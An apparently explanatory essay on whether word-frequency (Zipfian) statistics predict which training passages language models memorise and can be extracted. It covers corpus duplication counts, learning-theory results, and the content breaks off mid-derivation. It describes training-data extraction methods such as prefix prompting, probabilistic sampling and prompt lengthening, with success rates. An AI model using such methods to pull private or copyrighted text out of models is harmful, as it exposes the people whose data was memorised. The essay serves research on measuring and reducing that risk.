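# Does the Zipfian frequency tail of training text predict which rare sequences language models memorise and can later be extracted?

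## What Zipf's law, memorisation and extraction mean

Zipf's law describes a pattern found in almost any large body of text, in which a few words occur very often and most of the vocabulary occurs rarely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that can run to trillions of words, and they sometimes reproduce stretches of it word for word. Researchers use "memorisation" to mean that a model has retained a specific passage, and "extraction" to mean that someone has recovered the passage from the model. Both matter for privacy and copyright. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorised large numbers of its articles (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

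Language models reproduce only some of their training text, and how often a passage occurs in that text may help explain whether they reproduce it. If Zipf's law describes the frequencies of passages as well as words, a passage's frequency rank might predict whether a model has memorised it.

### Zipf's law and its tail

Count every word in a large collection of text and sort the words from most to least frequent. A word's rank is its place in that list. Zipf's law is the finding that frequency falls roughly as a power of rank:

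f(r) ≈ C / r^s

Here f(r) is the number of times the word at rank r occurs, C is a constant that depends on the collection, and the exponent s is close to 1 for words. If s is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, but the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the pattern in 1916, as Berman and Stapleton (2026) note in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*.

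Peter Norvig tallied 743.8 billion word mentions in Google's scanned books for *English Letter Frequency Counts*. The last column below shows the counts that Zipf's law predicts from the count for "the" when s is 1.

| Rank | Word | Mentions (billions) | Zipf's law with s = 1 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 53.10 | 53.10 |
| 2 | of | 30.97 | 26.55 |
| 3 | and | 22.63 | 17.70 |
| 5 | in | 16.89 | 10.62 |
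| 10 | it | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| 20 | this | 3.83 | 2.66 |
| 50 | no | 1.40 | 1.06 |

Zipf's law describes the overall shape of word frequencies well, but it is less accurate for individual words. "In" occurs about 60 per cent more often than the formula predicts, and "it" only 8 per cent more. The ten most common words in Norvig's count make up a quarter of all word occurrences. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) reports that the top ten account for over a fifth in a sample of Wikipedia text.

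The tail is the low-frequency end of the list, where most of the distinct words sit. Norvig's file omits nearly all of it, because he dropped every word with fewer than 100,000 mentions (and still had 97,565 distinct words). An item that occurs exactly once in a corpus is a singleton, and a word that does so is also called a hapax legomenon. Berman and Stapleton list singletons, sampling effects and the vocabulary of particular subjects among the reasons why the smooth curve fails for rare words. Rare words may also depart from the curve more systematically. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes how the frequencies of very rare words in the Gutenberg corpus fall along a second, steeper line with an exponent above two. With an exponent of two, doubling the rank cuts the frequency to a quarter instead of a half. So even for words, "the Zipfian tail" is an approximation, and it fits the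 rare items worst.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. N-grams and whole passages can be ranked by frequency, just as words can. The same counts also give the count spectrum, which is the number of distinct items that occur once, the number that occur twice, and so on.

### How a model learns from text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often pieces of words. (Linguists use "token" differently, for each occurrence of a word.) Developers train the model to predict the next token from the tokens before it. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Over a whole corpus, these adjustments capture grammar, facts and style, but the same objective can also raise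 the probability of one particular phone number after one particular name.

The model gives a probability for each next token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens, and the probability of a whole continuation is the product of these probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.005. To make the continuation more likely than not, the tokens need probabilities of about 0.99 each. A model that reliably produces 50 tokens of somebody's prose is therefore giving those tokens unusually high probabilities.

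### Memorised and extractable

A string is memorised when the model gives it a higher probability than its general predictability explains. Predictability matters because a good model can continue a run of consecutive numbers whether or not that exact run was in its training text. To measure this effect, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted two models of similar size to complete passages from the Pile, a large public collection of books, web pages and code. GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile, completed 40 per cent of the passages exactly. GPT-2, which was trained on a different web collection, completed about 6 per cent, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

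The comparison is stricter with a matched control, which is a string of the same kind and length, from a similar source, that was not in the training text. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) builds a calibrated statistical test on such controls and illustrates the need for them with a deliberately silly prompt that tells a chatbot to repeat a given sentence. The open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated training and non-training sentences at equal rates, so its success with the training sentences was not evidence of memorisation.

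Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorisation happens in training and that a copied output is only a symptom of it. They were replying to OpenAI, which had accused the Times of manipulating its prompts, and to the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if one measures its length precisely enough and decodes the number. Cooper and Grimmelmann seem to be right, because the instructions for decoding the toothpick's length would have to contain the article, whereas a prompt that quotes an article's opening does not contain the paragraphs that follow.

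A memorised string is extractable if the model reproduces it under a stated prompt and decoding method, which is the rule for turning the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same continuation. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often from only the 40 most likely tokens.

Researchers mostly test for memorisation in one of two ways. In prefix prompting, they give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the true text. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the prompt is "My phone number is", and the test is whether the digits follow. In unprompted generation, the model writes with no training text in its prompt, and the researchers search the output for training strings.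 This is closer to what an outsider without the training data could do, but it finds far less. An early attack of this type on GPT-2 found about 600 memorised examples in 40 gigabytes of training text. Using prefix prompting, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile. The models and datasets differ, so these results do not give a precise ratio between the two methods, and the GPT-2 figure was only a loose lower bound.

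### The 50-token test and its probabilistic version

Researchers usually test for extraction with a form of prefix prompting. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text, let it generate 50 more by greedy decoding, and count the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the original. The extraction rate is the share of passages extracted this way. In GPT-Neo's training data, 50 tokens came to about 25 English words, or 127 characters.

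The length is partly convention. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, describe 50 tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence. But there is also a good reason for it, because a model can produce shorter passages without having memorised them. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked for only ten tokens of Wikipedia text, matched controls passed about a quarter as often as training passages did.

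The result of an extraction test depends on the prefix. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33 per cent of their test strings from the six-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prefix, and 65 per cent with a 450-token prefix. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not produce the string from that particular prompt.

Greedy decoding also misses cases. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the greedy continuation matched the original passage, but the true 37th token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding took another token and never returned to the original, so the standard test counts the passage as a failure. Given the true 37th token, the model would have ranked each remaining token of the original first. Under sampling,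 it produced the whole 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2 per cent.

Their alternative is to measure the probability directly. Researchers run the model once over the full passage, read off the probability of each true token, and multiply. If the result is q, the chance of seeing the continuation at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of extracting it. The measure also distinguishes between strings that greedy decoding treats alike. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compare a continuation of probability 0.5, which should appear within about two samples, with one of probability 0.002, which needs about 500. A looser version of the measure also accepts strings that differ from the original in only a few tokens. It would include a case in which Llama 1 13B continued a sentence of *The Great Gatsby* correctly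 except for an ellipsis in place of the final full stop.

A model can memorise text that is practically impossible to extract. It may give a memorised 50-token continuation a probability of only 10^−21, which can still be higher than the probability of any comparable unseen prose. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate that generating such a string by sampling, at a thousand attempts a second, would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book can be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

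### Performance with and without the string

Counterfactual memorisation is a different measure, and confusing it with the 50-token test can reverse a conclusion about frequency. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

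Performance here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the true preceding text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition. Comparing just one pair of models that differ in a single document is too noisy, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and about 300 were not. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-options notice, one of many built on the same template, scored 0.04.

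In a set of about two million news articles, some 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate, and the more near-duplicates an article had, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.39). This is because a model trained without an article may still see its near-duplicates. If an article has ten, a random quarter of the data that leaves the article out will still include at least one of them about 94 per cent of the time, and a model trained on that quarter will predict the article well. A text that a model can recite from start to finish may therefore have a counterfactual score near zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correlation with the number of occurrences is positive when researchers instead measure memorisation by matching generated text against training text.

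### Two kinds of rarity and three claims

"Rare sequence" can mean that a string's words are rare or that the whole string is. A safety warning posted on a thousand pharmacy websites might be full of words like "keratoconjunctivitis" and "dehydroepiandrosterone", which are far down the frequency list. But its copy count, the number of times the exact string occurs in the training text, is 1,000. A private message such as "I will be late tonight, so start without me and leave some of the food in the oven" contains only common words, but if nobody else has written exactly that, it is a singleton, a string with a copy count of 1. The warning is therefore rarer than the message by word frequency but more common by copy count.

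The question of whether the Zipfian tail predicts memorisation conflates memorisation with extraction. It involves three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

The extraction rate rises with the number of times a string appears in the training data. To test this, researchers group training strings by number of copies, run the same extraction test on each group and compare the rates. They can also insert canaries, which are artificial strings, into the training data a known number of times.

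(b) Copy counts of long strings follow from Zipf's law for words. This holds only if word frequencies determine, at least roughly, how many 50-token or 100-token strings occur once, twice or a thousand times. They may not, because strings enter a corpus through both ordinary writing and wholesale copying, which can produce different patterns of counts.

(c) Frequency identifies which individual strings are memorised. This is a stronger claim than that the average extraction rate rises with frequency. Suppose that 1,000 strings each have 100 copies and that a model reproduces 300 of them. The extraction rate at that copy count is 30 per cent, perhaps far above the rate for strings that appear once, but copy count cannot distinguish the 300 from the other 700 because it is the same for all of them.

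## Counts of words, phrases and long strings in training text

Counts from real corpora contradict claim (b), that copy counts of long strings follow from Zipf's law for words. If the claim were true, the same pattern of repetition would hold for single words, phrases and passages of 50 tokens. But strings longer than about ten or twenty words almost never recur in ordinary writing, and those that do recur come mostly from copying and templates.

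### From ranks to counts

Zipf's law gives a word's count from its rank, and turning it around gives the count spectrum. Linguists call each distinct word a type. Because the list runs from most to least frequent, the rank of a word with count f is also the number of types that occur at least f times. Solving f = C / r^s for r shows that this number is proportional to f^(−1/s). The types that occur exactly f times are those that reach f but not f + 1, so their share of all types is

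share(f) = f^(−1/s) − (f + 1)^(−1/s)

For large f, the share of types that occur f times is close to another power law, proportional to f^−(1 + 1/s). When s is 1, the share is 1/(f(f + 1)), so half of all types occur once (singletons), a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. In general, the singleton share is 1 − 2^(−1/s), so a flatter rank curve (smaller s) has a larger share of singletons.

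If the approximation for large f, a pure power law with exponent 2, is used all the way down to f = 1, 61 per cent of types are singletons instead of 50. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015), in *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, tested both versions on 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. The version in the formula above passed a standard test of fit for about 40 per cent of the texts, and the pure power law for 15 per cent. Nearly half the texts fitted neither. The longest text that fitted the first version well was an edition of the letters of Charles and Mary Lamb, at 239,018 words. Its count spectrum has an exponent of 1.89, which implies that 46 per cent of its types are singletons.

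Direct counts give similar figures. *Application of a Quantum Ensemble Model to Linguistic Analysis* (2010) reports that singletons make up 40 to 60 per cent of the types in large samples, and that this share falls slightly as texts get longer.

Singletons, the words that occur only once, make up much of the vocabulary but very little of the text. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) describes a collection of more than 40,000 English books with 2.02 billion running words and 2.27 million distinct words, or types. Of these types, 11,042 occur at least 10,000 times each, and together they account for 93 per cent of the running words. If half of the types are singletons, those 1.1 million types make up less than 0.06 per cent of the text.

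### Measured exponents for words

*Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) reports an exponent of 1.0766 for English books published in 2000, but also reports that the value varies considerably with the range of words fitted.

 In large collections no single power law fits the whole rank curve.

At the top, the curve is flatter than Zipf's law predicts. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot allowed for this in 1953 by adding a constant b to the rank:

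f(r) = C / (r + b)^s

With s = 1, setting b to 0.4 reproduces the ratio of "of" to "the" in Norvig's Google Books count. The effect of b shrinks as rank grows, so it is negligible in the tail.

*Zipf's law in 50 languages* (2018) found that, in every language it covered, the rank-frequency curve is uneven over the top 200 words, smoother down to about rank 2,000 or 3,000, and steeper after that. *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions* (Williams, Bagrow and colleagues, 2014) places the start of the steeper fall for English at rank 5,849 and measures an exponent of about 1.65 beyond it.

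One explanation for the bend is that a language has a core vocabulary that everyone uses and an open-ended remainder. Williams and colleagues argue instead that the bend comes from pooling many texts. Each new book mostly repeats words from earlier books, so new words appear more and more slowly. In their example, two 12-word excerpts from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* have seven distinct words each but only ten together, because both contain "it", "was", "the" and "of".

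Their mixing account predicts that the bend should fall near the number of distinct words in an average book. In the English collection that number is 5,899, very close to the measured bend. When they sampled longer books, the bend moved to higher ranks, which would not happen if it marked a fixed core vocabulary. The match is poorer elsewhere. The Portuguese bend, for example, comes at more than twice the average book's vocabulary, which they attribute to some very short texts in the collection. The mixing account still seems better, and it applies even more strongly to training corpora, which pool millions of unrelated documents.

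The English tail is even steeper for a stretch before its exponent settles at 1.65, which may be why another analysis of Gutenberg books gave an exponent above two. The formula gives a smaller share of singletons for a steeper tail, with 34 per cent if s is 1.65 at every rank and 50 per cent if s is 1.

### Phrases

Longer phrases have flatter rank curves. In *Extension of Zipf's Law to Words and Phrases* (2002), Ha, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues counted n-grams in three years of the Wall Street Journal and in 19.5 million characters of Mandarin news. The table gives their exponents for the 1987 Journal, which has about 19 million words, and for Mandarin, where each character counts as one word. The singleton shares are calculated from the formula above.

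| Length of n-gram | s, English | Implied singletons | s, Mandarin | Implied singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 64% | 0.75 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 74% | 0.59 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 81% | 0.53 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 81% | 0.48 | 76% |

These shares are rough, because a straight line fitted to the whole curve may not fit its last step, but the direction is clear enough. Across all three years, "the" occurs 2.06 million times, "of the" 217,000 times and the most common three-word phrase, "the U. S.", 42,000 times. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with each added word, and most of those that occur appear only once.

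Ha and colleagues got a seemingly contrary result when they merged words and phrases of up to five words into one list. The combined curve had a slope close to −1 for all ranks beyond 100 in both languages. Their method counts each word several times because it belongs to several overlapping n-grams. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, avoided this by cutting clauses into phrases at random, with an even chance of a cut at each gap between words. In Wikipedia, the New York Times, Twitter and song lyrics, the exponent for phrases stayed near 1 over seven to nine orders of magnitude, compared with three or four for single words.

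Zipf's law fits a ranked list of words and phrases better than a list of words alone. Single words and short phrases make up the top of the combined list, and the curve drops sharply once phrases of about 10 to 20 words appear, because nearly every long clause is unique. A good fit to the whole list therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a 50-token passage recurs.

In web text, the most common n-grams of moderate length are runs of symbols. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the corpus of that name, counts 40.2 billion distinct 13-grams in the part taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Runs of dashes are the most common, with 11 million occurrences, followed by asterisks with 5.8 million. Standard forum text such as "select the forum that you want to visit" appears around 180,000 times, and the thousandth most common 13-gram appears about 20,000 times.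 If the counts fell as gradually as those for five-word phrases in the Wall Street Journal, the thousandth would appear about 600,000 times.

Overlapping runs inflate the counts at the top of this list, since a row of 100 dashes contains 88 runs of 13. Other corpora contain similar clutter. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten large corpora and found ten question marks in a row about 9 million times in C4, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. The footer "You can follow any responses to this entry through" was also among C4's most common 10-grams.

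Search indexes now allow exact counts in far larger corpora. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses counts from infini-gram, an index that covers 383 billion tokens of the Pile and 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, another open corpus. A lookup gives the number of copies of one chosen string, not a ranked list of all strings. It matches exact characters, so a capital letter or a curly apostrophe makes a different string, and the paper adds up the counts for each variant.

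### Why a 50-token string does not recur by chance

A short calculation shows why long strings behave differently from phrases. Information theorists measure unpredictability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. At 3 bits per token, each token has on average a one-in-eight chance of following the text before it. A particular string of 50 tokens then has a probability of about

2^(−3 × 50) = 2^(−150) ≈ 7 × 10^(−46)

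A corpus of 10 trillion tokens has about 10^13 places where the string could start, so the expected number of chance occurrences is 7 × 10^(−33). The corpus also has about 5 × 10^25 pairs of starting places, so the expected number of chance matches between any two places is 3.5 × 10^(−20) if all the text is equally unpredictable.

Three bits per token is a cautious estimate, because a higher figure would make repetition even rarer. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives the entropy of English as about 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows roughly the previous 100 characters. In GPT-Neo's training data, 50 tokens took up 127 characters, which at that rate is 165 bits, or 3.3 per token. In the web pages in *The Pile*, 50 tokens take up about 218 characters, or more than 280 bits.

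How often a string appears by chance depends strongly on its length. At 3 bits per token, a typical ten-token string should appear about 9,000 times in 10 trillion tokens without any copying. Each further token divides the expected count by eight, so it drops below one between 14 and 15 tokens. This agrees reasonably well with the sharp drop that Williams and colleagues found for phrases of 10 to 20 words, although their corpora were much smaller.

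The calculation assumes an average of 3 bits per token, but some text is far more predictable, such as a list of consecutive numbers or a standard legal notice. A 50-token string would be expected to occur once by chance in 10 trillion tokens if its entropy were about 0.86 bits per token, meaning that each token was on average 55 per cent likely given the previous ones. Formulaic text can be that predictable, but ordinary prose is not, so when a 50-token passage of ordinary prose occurs twice, a person or program almost certainly copied it.

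### Repeated passages in real corpora

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used the same reasoning to choose 50 tokens as the minimum length for a suspicious repeat. They searched four English datasets for exact repeats of at least that length and, separately, for nearly identical documents.

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in a repeated 50-token string |
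|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The token figure for LM1B is low because 90 per cent of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. The makers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, so their raw sources presumably contained more of them. One 61-word passage of muddled advice on wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4. Other repeats came from news sites that ran the same agency story, and from templates, such as a flight advertisement that changed only the cities, months and number of weekly flights.

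The number of times a long string occurs in training text varies widely. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) plotted how often each distinct 400-character sequence occurs in C4 and in OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Each corpus contains millions of sequences that occur ten or more times, and some sequences occur tens of thousands of times. Both corpora had already been deduplicated by whole document, which leaves a repeated paragraph in place if the pages around it differ.

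The distribution has a heavy tail but does not look like a single power law. Most of the groups of near-duplicate documents that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs (1.8 million). A power law in which most groups are pairs would predict at most a few dozen groups with more than 5,000 members. C4 had 280, including one with 250,933. Mass-produced pages seem to form a separate population of very large groups, in addition to the ordinary reposting that produces most pairs.

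Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed near-duplicate documents from a training corpus and then counted how often each remaining line and sentence occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2 per cent of the text by length, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1 per cent. For sentences, the figures were 42.9 and 16.7 per cent. The counts slightly overstate exact repetition because the team replaced numbers with a placeholder, so two notices that differed only in their dates counted as the same line.

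Words that occur only once make up well under 0.1% of running text, while lines that occur only once make up about half of it. A model therefore trains on unique lines far more often than on rare words.

Estimates of duplication vary widely between corpora. Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the Pile's 211 million documents had at least one exact copy of the whole document, largely because the Pile's makers deliberately repeated some sources. About half of RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's Llama model, consisted of duplicates. In the web corpus OSCAR, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times.

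Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. In an Armenian web corpus, *From Zero to Hero* (2026) flagged 22.4 per cent of 5.82 million documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) removed only 0.225 per cent of a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, mostly repeated uploads of the same scan or newspaper issue. That figure is a lower bound, because errors in the scanned text can hide a second edition of the same book.

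A small sample can also make a heavily duplicated corpus look almost clean. In a random 1 per cent of the Armenian corpus, a search found 449 duplicates among 57,801 documents, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent in the whole corpus. This is expected because any particular copy of a sampled document has only a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample too.

Extrapolating from small samples is risky even for looser kinds of similarity, such as similarity in meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured the distance in meaning between each document and its nearest neighbour, using 190 million educational web texts. In small samples, this distance shrank with corpus size along a power law, but in samples of more than 10 million documents it shrank much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster shrinkage began at about a tenth of that size.

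### Why the two tails have different causes

Word counts and copy counts both have heavy tails, but this does not show that they have a common cause, because heavy tails are easy to produce. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) analyses a text of random letters and spaces and shows that even its "words" follow a Zipf-like curve. Short words recur many times by chance, while almost all words beyond a critical length occur only once. Real language is much less random, but the calculation for 50-token strings describes the same kind of threshold.

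Past that threshold, word frequencies predict that nearly every string has a copy count of 1. They cannot explain why one passage occurs 61,036 times and another once. Copy counts depend on how many sites use a template, how many newspapers print an agency story and how often a crawler saves the same page. Corpora with similar word-frequency curves can therefore contain very different amounts of duplication. The curve has much the same shape in 50 languages, but the share of near-duplicate text runs from a fraction of a per cent in the old Polish books to more than 80 per cent in FineWeb-Edu.

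Developers also change copy counts directly. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, developers removed near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and then repeated selected material so that they could control the mix. A developer can cut a passage from 1,000 copies to one, or increase it from one to ten, and barely change the ranking of common words.

Claim (b) is therefore false for strings as long as those used in extraction tests. Zipf's law for words, together with the predictability of text, helps explain why short phrases recur and most long ones do not. It does not predict how many copies there are of the long strings that do recur, so researchers have to count them.

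Copy count also correlates with the kind of text. When Wang and colleagues inspected repeated passages by hand, the most frequent were mainly web templates, navigation menus, licences and advertisements. Passages with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts. Comparing extraction rates at 2 copies and at 2,000 therefore partly compares prose with boilerplate, which may be easier to predict even for a model that has never seen it.

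## What theory predicts for rare items, and tests on recalled facts

Copy counts show which strings are rare, but not whether a model stores them. The two main theories on that question are compatible, though they seem to give opposite answers. The long-tail theory is about the benefit of storing an item, and implies that an accurate learner must memorise items it has seen only once. Capacity theories imply that a finite model loses the rare items first, because its space is limited. Neither theory is mainly about exact 50-token strings, and nearly all the tests use labels or facts instead.

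### Why an accurate learner fits singletons

Image classifiers often fit nearly every label in their training data, including wrong ones, even when they make many mistakes on new images. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains this by the many rare cases in real data.

In Feldman's model, the data consists of N kinds of item. One kind might be a particular species of bird photographed in foliage. Each kind has a label and a frequency. The learner is given n labelled examples and has to predict the labels of new ones. It is also given a list of possible frequencies, but not which frequency belongs to which kind. It often cannot predict the label of a kind that doesn't appear in its examples.

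Suppose that half of the data comes from 500 fairly common kinds of example, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 684 kinds will appear exactly once, 184 of them common and 500 rare. Fitting the label of a common kind improves predictions for one in 1,000 future examples, while fitting the label of a rare kind improves them for one in a million. The learner cannot tell from a single example whether its kind is common or rare.

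If there are two possible labels and the learner guesses on all 684 singletons, its error rate rises by about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 184 common kinds. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the other 500 singletons with almost no increase in error, but one that doesn't know them has to fit all 684 to be sure of fitting the useful ones.

Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

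error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of kinds seen ℓ times whose labels the learner gets wrong)

The sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weight τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it occurred ℓ times in the sample:

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here E is an average over the possible frequencies α. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n, because 27 per cent of the singletons come from kinds with a frequency of 1/n and the rest contribute almost nothing.

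The theorem matters only if τ₁ is large enough, which depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If every kind were either very common or extremely rare, a sample could still contain many singletons, but ignoring them would barely increase the error on new data. A Zipf distribution has some kinds with frequencies near 1/n. With 50,000 kinds and an exponent of 1, each doubling of rank covers about 6 per cent of the data, so the kinds with frequencies between 1/(2n) and 1/n make up about 6 per cent for a wide range of sample sizes.

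Feldman works out the case of 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, and each one that the learner fails to fit lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate of about 15 per cent. For kinds seen twice, the same formula gives a loss of about 1.1/n, so fitting an item matters more as its count rises.

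Feldman measures memorisation by comparing predictions with and without the example in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues later did for text. By this measure, a model can fit a singleton's label without memorising it if the label follows from the rest of the data.

Experiments on image classifiers provide some direct evidence for the theory. Feldman cites work on differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. This training reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent, and other work found that the examples such models get wrong are mostly unusual ones. In a later study, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from image datasets, and accuracy on new images fell significantly.

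But the theorem is about labels. To fit the label of an unusual photograph of a plane, a model has to recognise similar photographs and link them to "plane", but it does not have to store the photograph. The theorem therefore does not show that a language model must store a passage word for word.

### From labels to whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to whole examples. One of the learning problems it studies is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation (Feldman's "kind") has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit.

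Suppose the learner has seen one example from subpopulation 17, and a test then presents a shorter opening of the same string. The bits are random, so the learner can predict the next one only if it has kept that bit from the training example. The test could stop anywhere, so the learner has to keep nearly all of them. In the version without noise, the information that the model retains about a singleton is at least

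((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε))

Here (d + 1)/2 is essentially the average length of an example, ε is how far the learner's error exceeds the best possible, and h is the binary entropy function, which is near zero when ε is small. For strings of 1,000 bits and an ε of 0.01, the model must retain about 430 of the 500 bits in an average example.

In the noisy version, some bits in each example are wrong. The learner cannot tell which bits are wrong from a single example, so it has to store the errors too. This comes closer to verbatim memorisation than Feldman's theorem does, because the learner retains details that are useless for prediction.

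The result does not depend on Zipf's law. Brown and colleagues also prove it for equally common subpopulations, provided there are about as many subpopulations as examples. About 37 per cent of the examples are then singletons. With enough extra data, every subpopulation appears more than once and no singletons remain, whereas an open-ended tail, like that of the vocabulary, keeps producing new singletons.

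This theorem does not establish that text can be extracted from a language model, for two reasons. First, information in a model's parameters may be impractical to recover. Brown and colleagues leave that question mostly open, although they recovered over 97 per cent of the bits of singletons on average when they attacked small classifiers trained on artificial data. Second, their proofs assume independent subpopulations, whereas passages of real text share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter. A language model can predict much of a passage without having seen it, so it has less to memorise.

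More examples from the same subpopulation reduce the need for memorisation. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied learners that recognise whether a new point belongs to a cluster. In their main example, a learner given n training points of d dimensions must retain about d/n bits of irrelevant detail. For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 10,000 bits with one point and 1,000 bits with ten. In another problem they studied, the amount falls much faster, as d/2^(2n), so five points of 10,000 dimensions require only about 10 bits.

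This theorem assumes independent examples, so it does not imply that exact repetition reduces memorisation. Ten different articles about the same election help a learner separate the common content from the wording of any one article, but ten exact copies of one article contain no more information than a single copy.

### Long-tail question answering

Early evidence for the capacity theory came from studies of question answering. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that models' accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant person or thing. In the same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models could answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects and needed to look up the rest. Sun and colleagues later confirmed that accuracy declines from popular to obscure subjects in a range of models.

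*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occur in OLMo's training corpus and tested recall in six versions of the model saved during training. In every language tested, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts. This relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger.

### The cut-off rank

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an explanation for why models lose rare facts. They assume that a model represents each fact as a direction in a D-dimensional space. There are more facts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up interference from others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√D, so a larger model has less interference between any two facts.

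The cut-off follows from a few steps. Suppose that the strength of a fact's signal is a power of its frequency f, written f^b. The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the interference:

f^b > 1/√D

By Zipf's law, the fact at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−s). Ignoring constants, the condition becomes

k^(−sb) > D^(−1/2)

This holds for every rank below a cut-off k*, where

k* ∝ D^(1/(2sb))

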